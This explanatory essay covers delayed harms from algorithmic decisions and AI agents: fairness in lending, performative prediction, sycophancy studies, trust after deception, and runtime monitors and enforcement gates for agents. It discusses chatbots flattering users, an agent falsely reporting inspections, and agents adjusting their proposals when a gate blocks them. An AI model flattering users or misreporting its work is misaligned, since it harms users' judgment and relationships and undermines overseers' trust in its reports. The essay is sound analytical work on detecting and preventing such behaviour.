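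The best-known model of feedback in machine learning is eight years old. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, asked whether lending rules meant to protect a disadvantaged group leave that group better off. In their model a bank sees only each applicant's credit score, x. Let π(x) be the share of the group with that score, τ(x) the fraction of those people to whom the bank lends, and Δ(x) the expected change in a borrower's score. The change in the group's mean score is then

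Δμ = Σ π(x) × τ(x) × Δ(x)

summed over all scores. The group improves if Δμ is positive, stagnates if it is zero and declines if it is negative. Liu and colleagues call a decline active harm.

In their simulations a repaid loan adds 75 points to the borrower's score and a default removes 150. For somebody who repays with probability p, the expected change is

75p − 150(1 − p) = 225p − 150

which is zero when p is two thirds. A borrower with a 90% chance of repaying can expect to gain 52.5 points, and one with a 50% chance can expect to lose 37.5. Lending to anyone below two thirds lowers the score it was supposed to help build.

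A bank that cares only about profit usually sets a higher bar for lending than protecting borrowers' scores would require. If a default costs it four times what a repaid loan earns, it breaks even when the probability of repayment is 4/5, so it turns away everyone whose score would be likely to fall, along with some people who would have gained. Liu and colleagues prove that as long as the bank's bar is the higher one, maximizing profit never lowers a group's mean score.

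Now suppose the bank must follow a fairness rule called demographic parity, which requires it to lend to both groups at the same rate. The small group has 100 members, of whom 20 have a 90% chance of repaying, 30 a 70% chance and 50 a 50% chance. The large group has 900 members, of whom 810 have a 95% chance and 90 a 50% chance. The bank earns one unit on each repaid loan and loses four on each default. Without the rule, it lends to 90% of the large group and 20% of the small one. It could equalise the rates by lending less to the large group, but most of its profit comes from that group. It makes more by lending to 90% of the small group.

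| Loans to the small group | Expected repayments | Expected defaults | Change in the group's mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (most profitable) | 18 | 2 | +10.5 |
| 50 | 39 | 11 | +12.75 |
| 84 | 56 | 28 | 0 |
| 90 (equal rates) | 59 | 31 | −2.25 |

An inspector who checks on the day of lending finds that the bank lends to 90% of each group, and passes it. The small group's mean score then falls by 2.25 points. The column of changes shows what Liu and colleagues call the outcome curve. As lending expands, the group first gains, then gains less, and eventually loses.

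Another criterion, equality of opportunity, requires equal lending rates among those who would repay. It does no better in this invented case, leading to about 93 loans and a fall of a little over 3 points. In other cases, equality of opportunity helps where demographic parity harms, or the reverse, and Liu and colleagues show that the two can't be ranked in general.

They also ran the model on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, comparing white non-Hispanic borrowers with black borrowers, who made up 18% of the modelled population. When a default cost the bank four times the profit on a repaid loan, demographic parity lowered the black group's expected mean score, but equality of opportunity and pure profit-seeking did not. When a default cost ten times the profit, none of the rules lowered it, presumably because the bank then lends much less to everyone.

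The fall in these scores was predicted by a model, not observed. The distribution of scores and the repayment rates came from data, but the gain of 75 and the loss of 150 were modelling choices. The model covers a single round of lending and assumes that a refusal leaves the applicant's score unchanged. If the bank underestimates how reliably the disadvantaged group repays, equal rates do harm in fewer cases. The study shows that a rule can look fair when it is applied and still harm the people it is meant to protect, but it provides little evidence of how often this happens in practice.

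Although the harm in this model comes late, a checker could have predicted it on the day of the loans. The checker would have needed the repayment probabilities and the two score changes, which a comparison of lending rates doesn't use. With those figures, the bank could also try to raise the group's score directly. Liu and colleagues suggest choosing the policy that raises it most for a limited loss of profit. In the example, that policy is to make 50 loans, which cost the bank 15 units and raise the mean score by 12.75 points.

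### Learning the delayed effect from records

Few lenders know how a loan affects its borrower two years later. Weber and colleagues designed an algorithm, ELF, that estimates the effect from past records. Each record holds an applicant's details, the prediction from the model used at the time, and a later outcome, such as the applicant's savings rate two years after the decision.

The records show how people fared under the old model, and the bank wants to know how they would fare under a new one. ELF estimates this with a weighted average of the recorded outcomes. Suppose the old model approved applicants of a certain kind 20% of the time and the new one would approve 60%. Each approved case of that kind then gets a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3, and each refused case gets a weight of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. This works only if the old model sometimes made each decision that the new one would make. If it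 never approved a certain kind of applicant, the records contain no evidence about how approval affects those applicants.

ELF trains a candidate model on part of the records and tests it on the rest. The candidate passes if the protected group's expected outcome reaches a chosen threshold with a chosen confidence, such as 95%. Otherwise ELF returns "No Solution Found". A result other than "good" or "bad" is useful in a checker because many delayed effects will be too uncertain to certify as either.

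For their guarantee, Weber and colleagues assume that the world has not changed since the bank collected its data, which they concede is awkward for delayed harms. A two-year outcome needs records at least two years old, and a ten-year outcome needs records from a decade ago, so the slowest harms have the most outdated evidence. They also assume that a given decision has the same effect on a given person whichever model makes it. That would probably be false if the bank lent to so many people that local house prices changed.

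Feedback of that wider kind is the subject of performative prediction, a field that Juan Perdomo and colleagues founded in 2020. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, survey it. In ordinary machine learning a model with parameters θ faces a fixed distribution of data. Here its deployment changes the data, so the distribution is itself a function of the model, D(θ), and the model's error once deployed is

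PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ))

Because θ appears twice, the model can reduce its error in two ways. It can fit the world as it is, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning, or push the world towards a state that is easier to predict, which they call steering. A video service does some of each when it predicts you will like a clip and therefore puts it at the top of the page.

Suppose a lender sets interest rates from its forecast of the default rate, and higher interest causes more defaults. If it forecasts a rate f, the actual rate turns out to be 5% + f/2. It first forecasts 5% and sees 7.5%. It then retrains, forecasts 7.5% and sees 8.75%. With further retraining, the forecasts approach 10%, where the forecast comes true and retraining changes nothing. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call a model performatively stable when it is the best one for the data that its own use produces, and they compare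 the situation to an echo chamber. An auditor who compared the lender's forecasts with its outcomes at that point would find no error, although half of the defaults result from the forecast. To find the harm, the auditor would need to know what the default rate would have been without the forecast, and can't learn that from the lender's records.

### Three weeks with a flattering chatbot

Chatbots often tell people that they are right, which researchers call sycophancy. Its effects may build up over many conversations. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) followed people for long enough to look for such a buildup. They ran five preregistered studies with 3,075 participants, all using GPT-4o. A sycophantic version of the model affirmed the user's views, and a neutral version set out several perspectives without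 taking sides.

The immediate effects were pleasant. After one conversation about a personal problem, 391 participants rated the sycophantic version higher than the neutral one for emotional support (d = 0.54, where d is the difference in standard deviations) and for making them feel validated (d = 0.73), but not for practical advice. In a separate study of 592 people, those who had talked to the sycophantic version expected that a friend, relative or partner would take slightly more effort to understand them (d = 0.18), and were more inclined to feel they had already talked about the matter enough.

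The longest study assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot had twelve conversations over three weeks. People generally preferred to take personal problems to friends and family, but users of the sycophantic chatbot had a weaker preference than users of the neutral one, by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. They were also a little less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 against 5.70). They spent as much time with other people, felt no less understood by them and showed no loss of intellectual humility. Social satisfaction was an exploratory measure, so that result in particular needs replicating.

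The evidence that these effects accumulate is less clear than the study's design might suggest. The shift in advice-seeking appeared early and then persisted, but if each conversation added to the damage, the shift should have kept growing. Of the measures participants reported after each session, only the feeling that the chatbot understood them rose over the three weeks. It rose faster with the sycophantic version, even though the chatbot had no memory of earlier conversations. Three weeks is also a short time in a friendship, and Ibrahim and colleagues leave open whether the effects would grow or level off over months.

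The topics were not typical of everyday use either. The researchers chose situations where the user was doing something possibly unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, because flattery could do the most harm there. They also had a second model remove validating language from the neutral version's replies. The comparison isolates the effect of affirmation well, but an ordinary chatbot probably falls somewhere between the two versions.

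A single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot can change what people intend to do. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. Those given a sycophantic one came away about a point more convinced, on a seven-point scale, that they had been in the right, and about half a point less willing to apologise or repair the relationship. They also rated its replies as better, trusted it more and were keener to use it again, so their ratings would not have revealed the harm.

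### Which norm a flattering reply breaks

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he skipped his sister's birthday dinner, blamed work and spent the evening on the sofa. The chatbot replies that he clearly needed the rest. Has the chatbot done anything wrong?

The chatbot may have broken a norm of honesty. If it tells him that he did nothing wrong but would tell the sister that his excuse was unkind, its answers contradict each other. That would be a hidden breach, which a checker could find within a minute by asking the chatbot the sister's question. But "you needed the rest" may well be true, and it doesn't contradict anything the chatbot would tell her.

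It is less clear whether the reply violated a norm of care. Encouraging somebody who plans to stop taking his heart medicine would be careless, since the harm is serious and easy to foresee, but one missed dinner carries little risk. Learned Hand's formula doesn't quite excuse the reply, though, because adding a sentence about the sister would also take little effort. But a chatbot that added such a sentence to every reply would be insufferable, and sometimes people want comfort rather than a verdict. It also matters what the man asked for, because if he wanted to know whether he had behaved badly, the reply avoided his question.

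If the reply was true, harmless in itself and roughly what he wanted, it broke neither norm.

A norm about rates fits the case better, such as "do not side with people far more often than a good adviser would". No single reply can break that norm, but a checker can test it without waiting three weeks. Cheng and colleagues gave eleven models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose readers had voted that the writer was in the wrong. On average, the models said the writer was not at fault in 51% of cases. Forum votes are an imperfect standard, and Cheng and colleagues note that their human comparisons probably reflect American norms, but it is hard to attribute such a wide gap to culture.

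On this view, the developer is at fault for training and releasing a model with such a rate. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) explain in *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* that the rate gets so high because developers train models on people's choices between two replies, which people make before either reply has had any consequences. OpenAI has already had to roll back overly flattering updates.

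A developer could defend sycophancy by citing users' preference for it, but that preference doesn't mean they have agreed to what a month of such conversations may do to their friendships. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three versions, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They chose after three exchanges with each, mostly because they felt it understood them best or was easiest to talk to.

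### Lost trust and misplaced trust

Trust is an expectation about how someone will behave, and it guides how much one relies on them. It is lost when the expectation falls, and misplaced when the expectation is higher than their conduct warrants. The customer with the cracked kettle had misplaced trust in the shop by the missed deadline, if not earlier, and she lost that trust when she read her bank statement. She was harmed by relying on the shop in the meantime, not by the loss of trust, which made her beliefs more accurate.

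A fall in trust is not always a harm, and steady trust does not show that all is well. People can also lose trust in someone who has done nothing wrong, which harms both sides.

People can keep trusting an unreliable source for as long as they don't see evidence of its errors. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer 30 two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discuss five of them with a chatbot. In the first four discussions, the chatbot argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. When participants learned the correct answer after each discussion, a chatbot that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and Jones and colleagues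 conclude that the two chatbots were equally persuasive.

Reliance tended to start high and to fall only when participants saw evidence of mistakes. In the first experiment, undergraduates answered puzzles with no money or health at stake, and people might be warier of advice about a mortgage. But the researchers could reveal the puzzles' answers within minutes, while advice about a career or a marriage may take years to prove wrong, if it ever does.

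### How one lie affects a long record

Suppose a wholesaler's agent has told a café owner twenty times that it inspected her order before dispatch, and she has never checked. She thinks there is a 90% chance that the agent is honest, in which case 1% of its reports are false by mistake. Otherwise, it skips the inspection and lies about it in 30% of its reports. Since she can't tell a true report from a false one, the twenty reports give her no reason to change her estimate of the agent's honesty.

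Then she happens to see the warehouse log for the twenty-first order and finds that nobody inspected it. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the agent is honest becomes

(0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.30) ≈ 0.23

The discovery also changes her view of the twenty earlier orders. Before it, she would have expected 0.8 false reports among them, and now she should expect about 4.7. Any breach among those orders took place months ago, but she now has a reason to go back and look.

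If she had instead checked all twenty reports and found them true, then after the false report on the twenty-first order she would still be 99.7% confident that the agent was honest, and she would put that report down to a mistake. An agent that lies 30% of the time would almost never give twenty true reports in a row.

Many reputation systems count good and bad outcomes. One that recorded each uncontested report as good would give this agent 20 successes and one failure, a score of about 95%, whether or not anyone had checked the reports. Such a score is least reliable for agents whose failures are hard to see. The calculation also assumes that she considers only two types of agent. If she allowed for an agent that had lied only once, under pressure, the earlier orders would look less suspect.

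### Repairing trust

People treat a lie differently from other bad conduct that does them the same harm. Knowledge at Wharton gives the example of a friend who forgets to return a rented DVD and a friend who claims to have returned it while it sits on top of his television. Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006) tested the difference in *Promises and lies* with a game played for money. In each round, a participant received $6 and could keep it or pass it to a partner. Passing tripled it to $18, and the partner decided how much to send back.

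The partner followed a script, returning nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in every later one. Before the first two rounds, half of the participants also received messages in which the partner said it would return a substantial amount. Every participant who passed the money therefore saw the same behaviour, but only those who had received the messages were also lied to. Before the third round, some participants received a promise to behave better, an apology, or both.

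Without the lie, a run of fair returns restored trust, and a promise sped up the recovery. After the lie, trust did not fully recover, even when participants received a promise and an apology and then saw the partner behave well. Promises also worked less well on people the partner had already deceived. The experiment tracked trust for only a few rounds of a laboratory game, so it can't show that trust would stay damaged for years. Schweitzer and colleagues had predicted the pattern, reasoning that a lie makes the bad conduct look intentional. A partner who returns nothing may be confused or testing the game, but those excuses are less plausible if the partner first promised a generous return.

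An apology can make matters worse. Schweitzer and colleagues describe a 2004 experiment in which Peter Kim and others showed people a job candidate accused of filing an incorrect tax return. Apologising earned the candidate more trust when the accusation was incompetence, but denial worked better when it was dishonesty. Training an AI agent on how much people trust it after a mistake would therefore reward denial in the cases where the truth matters most.

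Research on robots also suggests that words have a limited ability to repair trust. *When Robots Say No* (2025) reviews work in which Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert tried apologies, denials, promises and explanations after a robot had let people down several times. None brought trust back to its earlier level. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), which concerns robots that recover from their own failures, reports that trust drops more sharply when a robot breaks a promise to do better than after simpler attempts at repair. The promise creates a new commitment, so breaking it adds a second norm violation to the first.

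Better performance seems to do more than an apology to restore trust. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026) cites a study in which a visible improvement to the system raised trust above its starting point. This fits the café owner's case, where she could tell an honest agent from a dishonest one only through reports she could verify. It also suggests fixing the fault first, then letting the user check the fix, and keeping the apology short.

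Most of this evidence covers a single session. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) found that people broadly prefer chatbot apologies that explain the mistake, but it tested only one scripted apology for one error. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) surveyed users once and called for studies that follow them for longer. Ibrahim and colleagues have since followed people for three weeks, but they measured advice-seeking and social satisfaction, and their chatbots told no lies. Jones and colleagues let users discover errors, but only over five conversations. How people treat an assistant in the months after they catch it deceiving them is still largely guesswork.

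### Why a shared loss of trust is hard to trace

A customer who stops trusting a shop can usually say why. Explaining why thousands of people now trust something less is much harder, even if each of them has a reason.

Part of the difficulty is that a harm can have several causes, none of which was necessary. Suppose a shop's agent breaks twelve promises in a year, and people in the town stop ordering once they have heard of three. A woman who has heard of five would have left even if any one of them had never happened. Courts often ask whether a harm would have occurred without the defendant's act. No single broken promise counts as a cause under that test, although together they drove her away. Still, each of the twelve is a breach with its own date, so an investigator can list them without knowing which one drove away which customer.

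Flattery leaves no such list. Ibrahim and colleagues found a gap in social satisfaction of 0.19 points between users of the sycophantic and neutral versions after twelve conversations of at least seven turns each. Spread evenly over 84 replies, that is about 0.002 points per reply, far too little for anyone to notice. Even identifying which people were affected is hard. If satisfaction follows a normal distribution in both groups, a random user of the sycophantic version would be less satisfied than a random user of the neutral one about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the versions had no effect. The experiment can show that flattery lowered satisfaction in the group without identifying anyone it affected.

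Anderson and colleagues describe the same obstacle from the developer's side. In press accounts of people whose long conversations with chatbots ended in delusion, families describe weeks of growing reliance and lost sleep, and rarely a single catastrophic reply. Developers have the same trouble with such cases in training as investigators do, because the outcome appears weeks later and doesn't show which of several hundred replies to discourage.

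Distrust also spreads to people who weren't involved in the original dealings. Somebody who reads that one shop's chatbot lied about refunds may stop believing another shop's chatbot, even though the second shop has paid every refund on time. The second shop then loses business though it did nothing wrong, and its logs contain nothing to explain the loss. Ibrahim and colleagues could detect a small effect because they had assigned some people to a different chatbot from the start. The effect of a news story is harder to isolate because the story reaches everyone in the same week, leaving no comparable group who never heard it.

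## What a checker can conclude from an unfinished record

Even a complete and accurate log cannot include events that have not happened yet. Runtime verification, a branch of computer science, studies what a checker can conclude from such a log. It evaluates a running system from the events seen so far, whereas a related technique, model checking, examines every behaviour of a model of the system in advance. *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026) describes a monitor as something that observes an execution step by step and gives a verdict based on the information available at that point.

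### Three verdicts

A record is finite, but the theory treats a complete history as endless, since nobody knows in advance when a service will be switched off. Let N be the set of complete histories that comply with a norm, and let H(u) be the set of all complete histories that begin with the record u. A record is a bad prefix if every possible continuation violates the norm, and a good prefix if every possible continuation complies. In symbols, which are equivalent to those of Bauer (2010), in *Monitorability of ω-regular languages*,

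u is bad if H(u) ∩ N = ∅

u is good if H(u) ⊆ N

The checker returns "violated" after a bad prefix, "satisfied" after a good one, and "undecided" after any other record. A record without misconduct is usually undecided, because misconduct may still follow. The verdicts "violated" and "satisfied" are permanent, because any continuation of a longer record is also a continuation of the shorter record it extends.

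A safety norm requires that something bad never happens. "Safety" is a technical term here and has no special connection with danger. Whenever a history violates a safety norm, some finite part of it proves the violation. That is, every history h outside N begins with a record u such that H(u) ∩ N = ∅. A liveness norm requires that something good eventually happens, and no finite record can prove a violation, because H(u) ∩ N ≠ ∅ for every record u. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, call the mirror image of safety a guarantee property. Whenever a history complies with a guarantee norm, some finite part of it proves the compliance.

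Four norms for the kettle shop show how these definitions work.

| Norm | When a checker can return "violated" | When it can return "satisfied" |
|---|---|---|
| Never delete the audit log | At the deletion | Never |
| Pay the refund within five days | When the fifth day ends without payment | At the payment, if in time |
| Pay the refund eventually | Never | At the payment |
| Cause no injury within ten years | At the injury | When the ten years end |

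The audit-log norm is a safety norm, and an agent that has kept it for years could still break it tomorrow. "Pay the refund eventually" is both a liveness norm and a guarantee norm, so a checker can confirm that the shop has complied but never that it has failed. Each of the two norms with time limits is both a safety norm and a guarantee norm. Amjad and colleagues prove that norms of this kind are exactly those for which every history eventually produces a definite verdict. For the injury norm, the verdict may take ten years, and the checker needs a record that shows injuries and what caused them.

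Suppose the shop promised on 3 March to pay the refund within five days, by the end of 8 March, but paid it on 11 March.

| Record up to the end of | What happened that day | Pay within five days | Pay eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | Agent promises $40 | Undecided | Undecided |
| 4 to 7 March | Nothing | Undecided | Undecided |
| 8 March | Nothing | Violated | Undecided |
| 11 March | Shop pays $40 | Violated | Satisfied |

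If the shop had paid on 6 March, it would have satisfied both norms that day. An action-time checker has to give its verdict on 3 March, but on that day neither norm can be decided unless the shop pays at once.

The verdict on 8 March depends on an entry being absent from the log, so the checker needs a clock. A program that runs only when a new entry arrives would stay at "undecided" after the deadline passed. If the next entry were the customer's complaint on 20 March, the program would report the breach on the day she discovered it herself. Bollig concludes that such a program may need a timeout or some other way to react to the passage of time.

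### Why no checker can do better

A checker is sound if it never returns a definite verdict that turns out to be false. Suppose the record so far has two possible continuations, one that complies with the norm and one that violates it. The checker's verdict depends only on the record so far, so it is the same in both cases. Since "violated" would be false in the first case and "satisfied" in the second, a sound checker must return "undecided".

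This proof makes no assumption about the checker's intelligence or computing power, so it still holds if a better model replaces a small one. Choosing the verdict at random doesn't help either, because a checker that sometimes returns "satisfied" at u will sometimes be wrong. The checker can still estimate the probability of a violation without giving a definite verdict.

The same reasoning applies to hidden breaches, except that the breach has already happened and the checker cannot tell two different pasts apart. Engineers call a system diagnosable if an observer will always learn of a fault after it occurs. Bollig gives several small examples in which the fault itself is invisible.

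- In one, a visible signal follows every fault after a fixed delay and appears in no other circumstances, so the observer finds out on schedule.
- In another, the signal always comes eventually, but it may take arbitrarily long.
- In a third, the system looks the same for ever whether or not the fault occurred, and waiting is useless.

If plaster always blistered within five years over a missing damp-proof membrane, and never blistered for any other reason, the builder who left out the membrane would certainly be found out by then. But a flood can also blister plaster, so the owner has to open up the floor to check whether the membrane is missing.

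### Promises without a deadline

From an unfinished record, a checker can conclude that the norm "pay this refund eventually" has been satisfied, but never that it has been violated. It can never reach either verdict on the more general norm "every promise is eventually kept". Amjad and colleagues prove this for the equivalent rule that a system eventually acknowledges every request.

However long the record of the shop's dealings is, the shop can still comply with the norm or violate it. It could pay everything it owes and keep every later promise on the day it makes it, which would comply, or it could make one more promise tomorrow and never keep it, which would be a violation. By the proof above, a sound checker therefore returns "undecided" forever. This is true even after a thousand unpaid refunds, because the shop might still pay them all, and after a thousand paid ones, because the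 next might go unpaid.

A norm is called monitorable if, after every record, at least one continuation would lead to a definite verdict:

for every record u there is a continuation v such that uv is good or bad

The norm "Pay this refund eventually" is monitorable because a payment would settle it, although a checker will wait forever if the shop never pays. Safety norms are also monitorable, as is any norm that combines finitely many safety and guarantee norms with "and", "or" and "not". Bollig reports that deciding whether a norm is monitorable is PSPACE-hard when the norm is written in the usual logic for such rules. Most computer scientists believe that this rules out any quick general test.

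One remedy is to let the checker revise its verdict. Amjad and colleagues describe a proposal by Bauer and others in which a checker that would have returned "undecided" instead gives a presumptive verdict, based on what the verdict would be if the record ended now. The shop would be presumptively in violation while any refund was outstanding and presumptively compliant once it had paid them all. The verdict could switch many times. It is useful for tracking open promises, but nobody should punish an agent based on it.

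The other remedy is to add a deadline. "The shop keeps every promise within thirty days" is a safety norm, and a checker can report a breach as soon as a promise has gone unkept for thirty days. But adding the deadline changes the norm, because a shop that keeps a promise on the thirty-first day now commits a breach, though it would have complied with the original.

A checker can still enforce part of a norm that mixes both kinds of requirement. Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider proved that every norm is the combination of a safety norm and a liveness norm, and Amjad and colleagues prove it again by another route. In "Refund every customer eventually, and never pay the wrong person", the first half is the liveness norm and the second is the safety norm. A checker can report a payment to the wrong person as a breach at once, even though the refund requirement stays undecided.

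### Ruling out continuations

These results depend on which continuations count as possible. The classical theory allows all of them because it treats the system as a black box that might do anything next. This is prudent with an unfamiliar program but often too cautious. If S is the set of histories that the system can actually produce, the checker can replace H(u) with H(u) ∩ S in the definitions. With fewer continuations to consider, it may reach a verdict earlier.

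Bollig's example is a system that repeats a routine event until either an error or another event, such as an all-clear, occurs. After that it produces only routine events. The norm is that no error ever occurs. A checker without a model of the system could never return "satisfied". A checker with one can return it as soon as it reads the all-clear, because no error can follow.

With knowledge of this sort, a checker could settle the kettle refund case on 3 March. If the shop has given its bank an instruction that nobody can cancel, and the bank always carries out such instructions, every remaining continuation includes the payment. If a court has frozen the shop's only account until April, every remaining continuation violates the promise. The promise was then impossible to keep from the start, like a reminder promised by a chatbot with no scheduler. A checker can even settle the ten-year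 injury norm early if the manufacturer recalls a batch of faulty kettles and crushes them all unsold, because none of them will burn anyone.

The proof about two continuations still holds, with "possible" now meaning possible according to the checker's model of the system. If the model includes histories that could never happen, some verdicts will be delayed but still correct. Leaving out a history that can happen is more serious, because a definite verdict may then be false. For example, a checker whose model excluded bank failures would return "satisfied" on 3 March, which would be wrong if the bank collapsed on 5 March before making the payment.

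Such a model is hard to build for an AI agent. Even someone with a copy of the agent's program cannot predict what it will do next week, because its actions will depend on messages that nobody has written yet. A checker can therefore rule out possibilities most safely from the agent's surroundings, such as its tools and the instructions it cannot revoke.

### From detecting to enforcing

So far the checker has only reported violations. Cassar (2018), in *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement*, distinguishes monitors that detect a violation from those that react to it afterwards and those that prevent it. A monitor that prevents violations is called an enforcer, and it normally has to be both sound and transparent. It is sound if the resulting behaviour always complies with the norm, and transparent if it doesn't change behaviour that would have complied anyway. Soundness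 alone is easy to achieve, since blocking every payment would prevent every wrong payment.

Fred Schneider showed in 2000 that execution monitors, which watch a program and stop it when it is about to break a rule, can enforce only safety properties. Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker later studied more powerful enforcers called edit automata, which can suppress an action, release it later, or insert an action the program did not take.

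*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) extends this theory to AI agents that send email, move money and call other tools. The enforcer is a gate that receives each action before it takes effect, along with the record of earlier actions, and then allows, blocks or replaces the action. Ray proves that a gate can enforce a norm soundly and transparently if and only if the norm is a safety norm and the gate can determine which records are bad.

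If the norm is a safety norm, the gate can block any action that would complete a bad prefix. Now suppose it is not a safety norm. Then some violating history contains no bad prefix, so however much of it has happened, some compliant history begins the same way. A transparent gate therefore has to allow every action in the violating history, so it isn't sound.

Ray's example is the norm that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. When the agent proposes a payment, the gate can't determine whether a confirmation will come. Blocking the payment may interrupt a history that would have complied, but once the gate allows the payment, it can't take the money back. As long as the payment can wait, an edit automaton can enforce this norm by holding the payment until the agent issues the confirmation and then releasing both.

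Many useful norms pass Ray's test. A gate can enforce "Send nothing after the user withdraws permission" by remembering whether the user has withdrawn permission. It can enforce "Never transfer more than $500 a day to any one recipient" by keeping a daily total for each recipient, so a gate with a memory can prevent some cumulative breaches.

The theorem also has assumptions that real deployments may not meet. Some norms depend on questions of meaning, such as whether an email contains personal data. The theorem assumes that the gate receives correct answers to these questions, but in practice a fallible model supplies them. The theorem does not account for how the agent responds when the gate blocks it. Ray tested this with a small agent exposed to attacks in 949 episodes. Without a gate, 45 attacks succeeded. A gate that relied on a three-billion-parameter model reduced this to four, but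 it blocked 78% of calls, and the share of tasks completed fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. In a separate comparison of 389 matched cases, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and five succeeded only with it. Ray takes those five as evidence that blocking an agent changes what it proposes next.

A gate that can only block or replace actions also can't enforce a deadline such as "Pay within five days", even though this is a safety norm. In Ray's model, every violation is an action that the agent proposes. Here the violation occurs at midnight on 8 March, when the agent may not be proposing any action, so the gate may have nothing to block or replace. Ray notes that earlier work by David Basin and others separates events that an enforcer controls from those it can only observe. To enforce the deadline, the enforcer would have to insert the payment itself on the last day, which requires the authority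 to pay and $40 in the account.

### Escrow and other changes of norm

The shop could put the money in escrow before it promises the refund. On 3 March, it would hand $40 to a third party with instructions to pay the customer by a fixed date. The checker can then apply a new norm, "do not promise a refund unless the money is already in escrow". Whether a promise complies with this norm depends only on what happened before it. If the agent tries to send the promise without a deposit, the message would complete a bad prefix, and a gate can block it.

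Escrow rules out the continuations in which the shop forgets to give the customer her $40, changes its mind or spends the money elsewhere. She could still lose the money if the third party fails or steals the deposit, so escrow is worthwhile only if the third party is more reliable than the shop.

If the shop already has the money, it could refund the customer on 3 March, which would be better for her and easier to check. Escrow is more useful when the payment depends on something that hasn't happened yet. If the shop will pay only once the customer has sent back the cracked kettle, a deposit protects her from losing both the kettle and the money. But another checker, working later with better evidence, then has to judge whether the parcel contains the right kettle.

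A scheduled payment is cheaper than escrow but protects the customer less. The shop keeps its money until the due date, so it can cancel the payment or empty the account. The checker therefore needs two further norms, both safety norms. The agent must not cancel a scheduled refund unless the customer releases the shop, and the balance must never fall below the total of outstanding refunds. Suppose the shop has $200 in the bank and owes refunds of $40, $25 and $60, a total of $125. A gate would allow a $70 stock order, which leaves $130, but block a $90 order, which leaves $110. The gate would have to keep monitoring the balance until the last refund was paid, and it could not stop a bank fee from pushing the balance too low.

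These arrangements work because $40 is worth the same to the customer whether the shop or a third party pays it. Many promises have no such substitute. If the agent promises that a member of staff will read a complaint carefully next week, the shop can't deposit a careful reading today. It could post a $20 bond that goes to the customer if nobody reads the complaint. The bond would give the shop a reason to act and the customer some compensation, but if it were paid out, her complaint would still be unread. Someone would also have to decide next week whether the reading had been careful.

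An open-ended promise, such as "We'll refund you eventually", is hard to secure with escrow for a different reason. The third party has no date on which to release the money, and if the parties choose one, the promise becomes one with a deadline.

The ten-year injury norm is harder to replace than either. An insurer can set money aside to compensate anyone a kettle burns, but the norm was that the kettle should burn nobody for ten years. The shop can instead adopt a conduct norm, such as testing the wiring of every kettle before selling it, but a kettle that passes may still burn someone in its eighth year.

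## How often a checker must be wrong at the time of the act

A sound checker has to return "undecided" on most promises, but somebody still has to send the message or hold it back. If neither escrow nor a substitute norm decides the case, the checker must act on a probability and will sometimes be wrong. Its minimum error rate can be derived statistically.

Suppose a large retailer's AI agent promises 10,000 refunds in a year. Each promise is permissible when the agent makes it, but the retailer fails to pay 200 of the refunds on time. A checker reads every message before it goes out and either approves or blocks it. If the checker blocks a message, a member of staff deals with the customer instead. The checker's only warning sign is a mention that a manager has to sign off the refund. This sign appears in 1,000 promises, and 120 of those refunds miss the deadline. The other 80 late or unpaid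 refunds are among the 9,000 promises without the sign.

### The smallest possible error rate

Let X be what the checker sees, V the event that a violation follows if the checker approves the act, and η(x) the probability of V when X has the value x. If the checker approves such an act, it is wrong with probability η(x). If it blocks the act, it is wrong with probability 1 − η(x). The best it can do is pick the verdict that is less likely to be wrong. Averaged over all acts, this gives the smallest possible error rate,

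E[min(η(X), 1 − η(X))]

which statisticians call the Bayes error. No checker that sees only X can do better, however it reaches its verdicts. Choosing at random doesn't help, because an average of two error rates is never below the smaller one. Real checkers usually do worse, since they have to estimate η and their forecasts contain errors of their own.

In the example, η is 120/1,000 = 0.12 for marked promises and 80/9,000 ≈ 0.009 for unmarked ones. Both are below one half, so the best rule approves everything and makes 200 errors, a rate of 2%. Blocking the marked promises would produce 880 false alarms and still miss 80 violations, a total of 960 errors.

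The best checker by this measure is therefore right 98% of the time and catches no violations. The measure gives equal weight to an error that makes a customer wait a day for a human reply and an error that means a customer never gets her money.

### When a miss costs more than a false alarm

Let M be the cost of approving an act that leads to a violation and F the cost of blocking a harmless one. Blocking is cheaper on average when η(x) × M is greater than (1 − η(x)) × F, which is the same as

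η(x) > F / (F + M)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold is one half. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold falls to 1/11, or about 9.1%. The marked promises, at 12%, are above this lower threshold.

| Rule | Violations missed | Harmless promises blocked | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 200 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Block marked promises | 80 | 880 | 1,680 |
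| Block everything | 0 | 9,800 | 9,800 |

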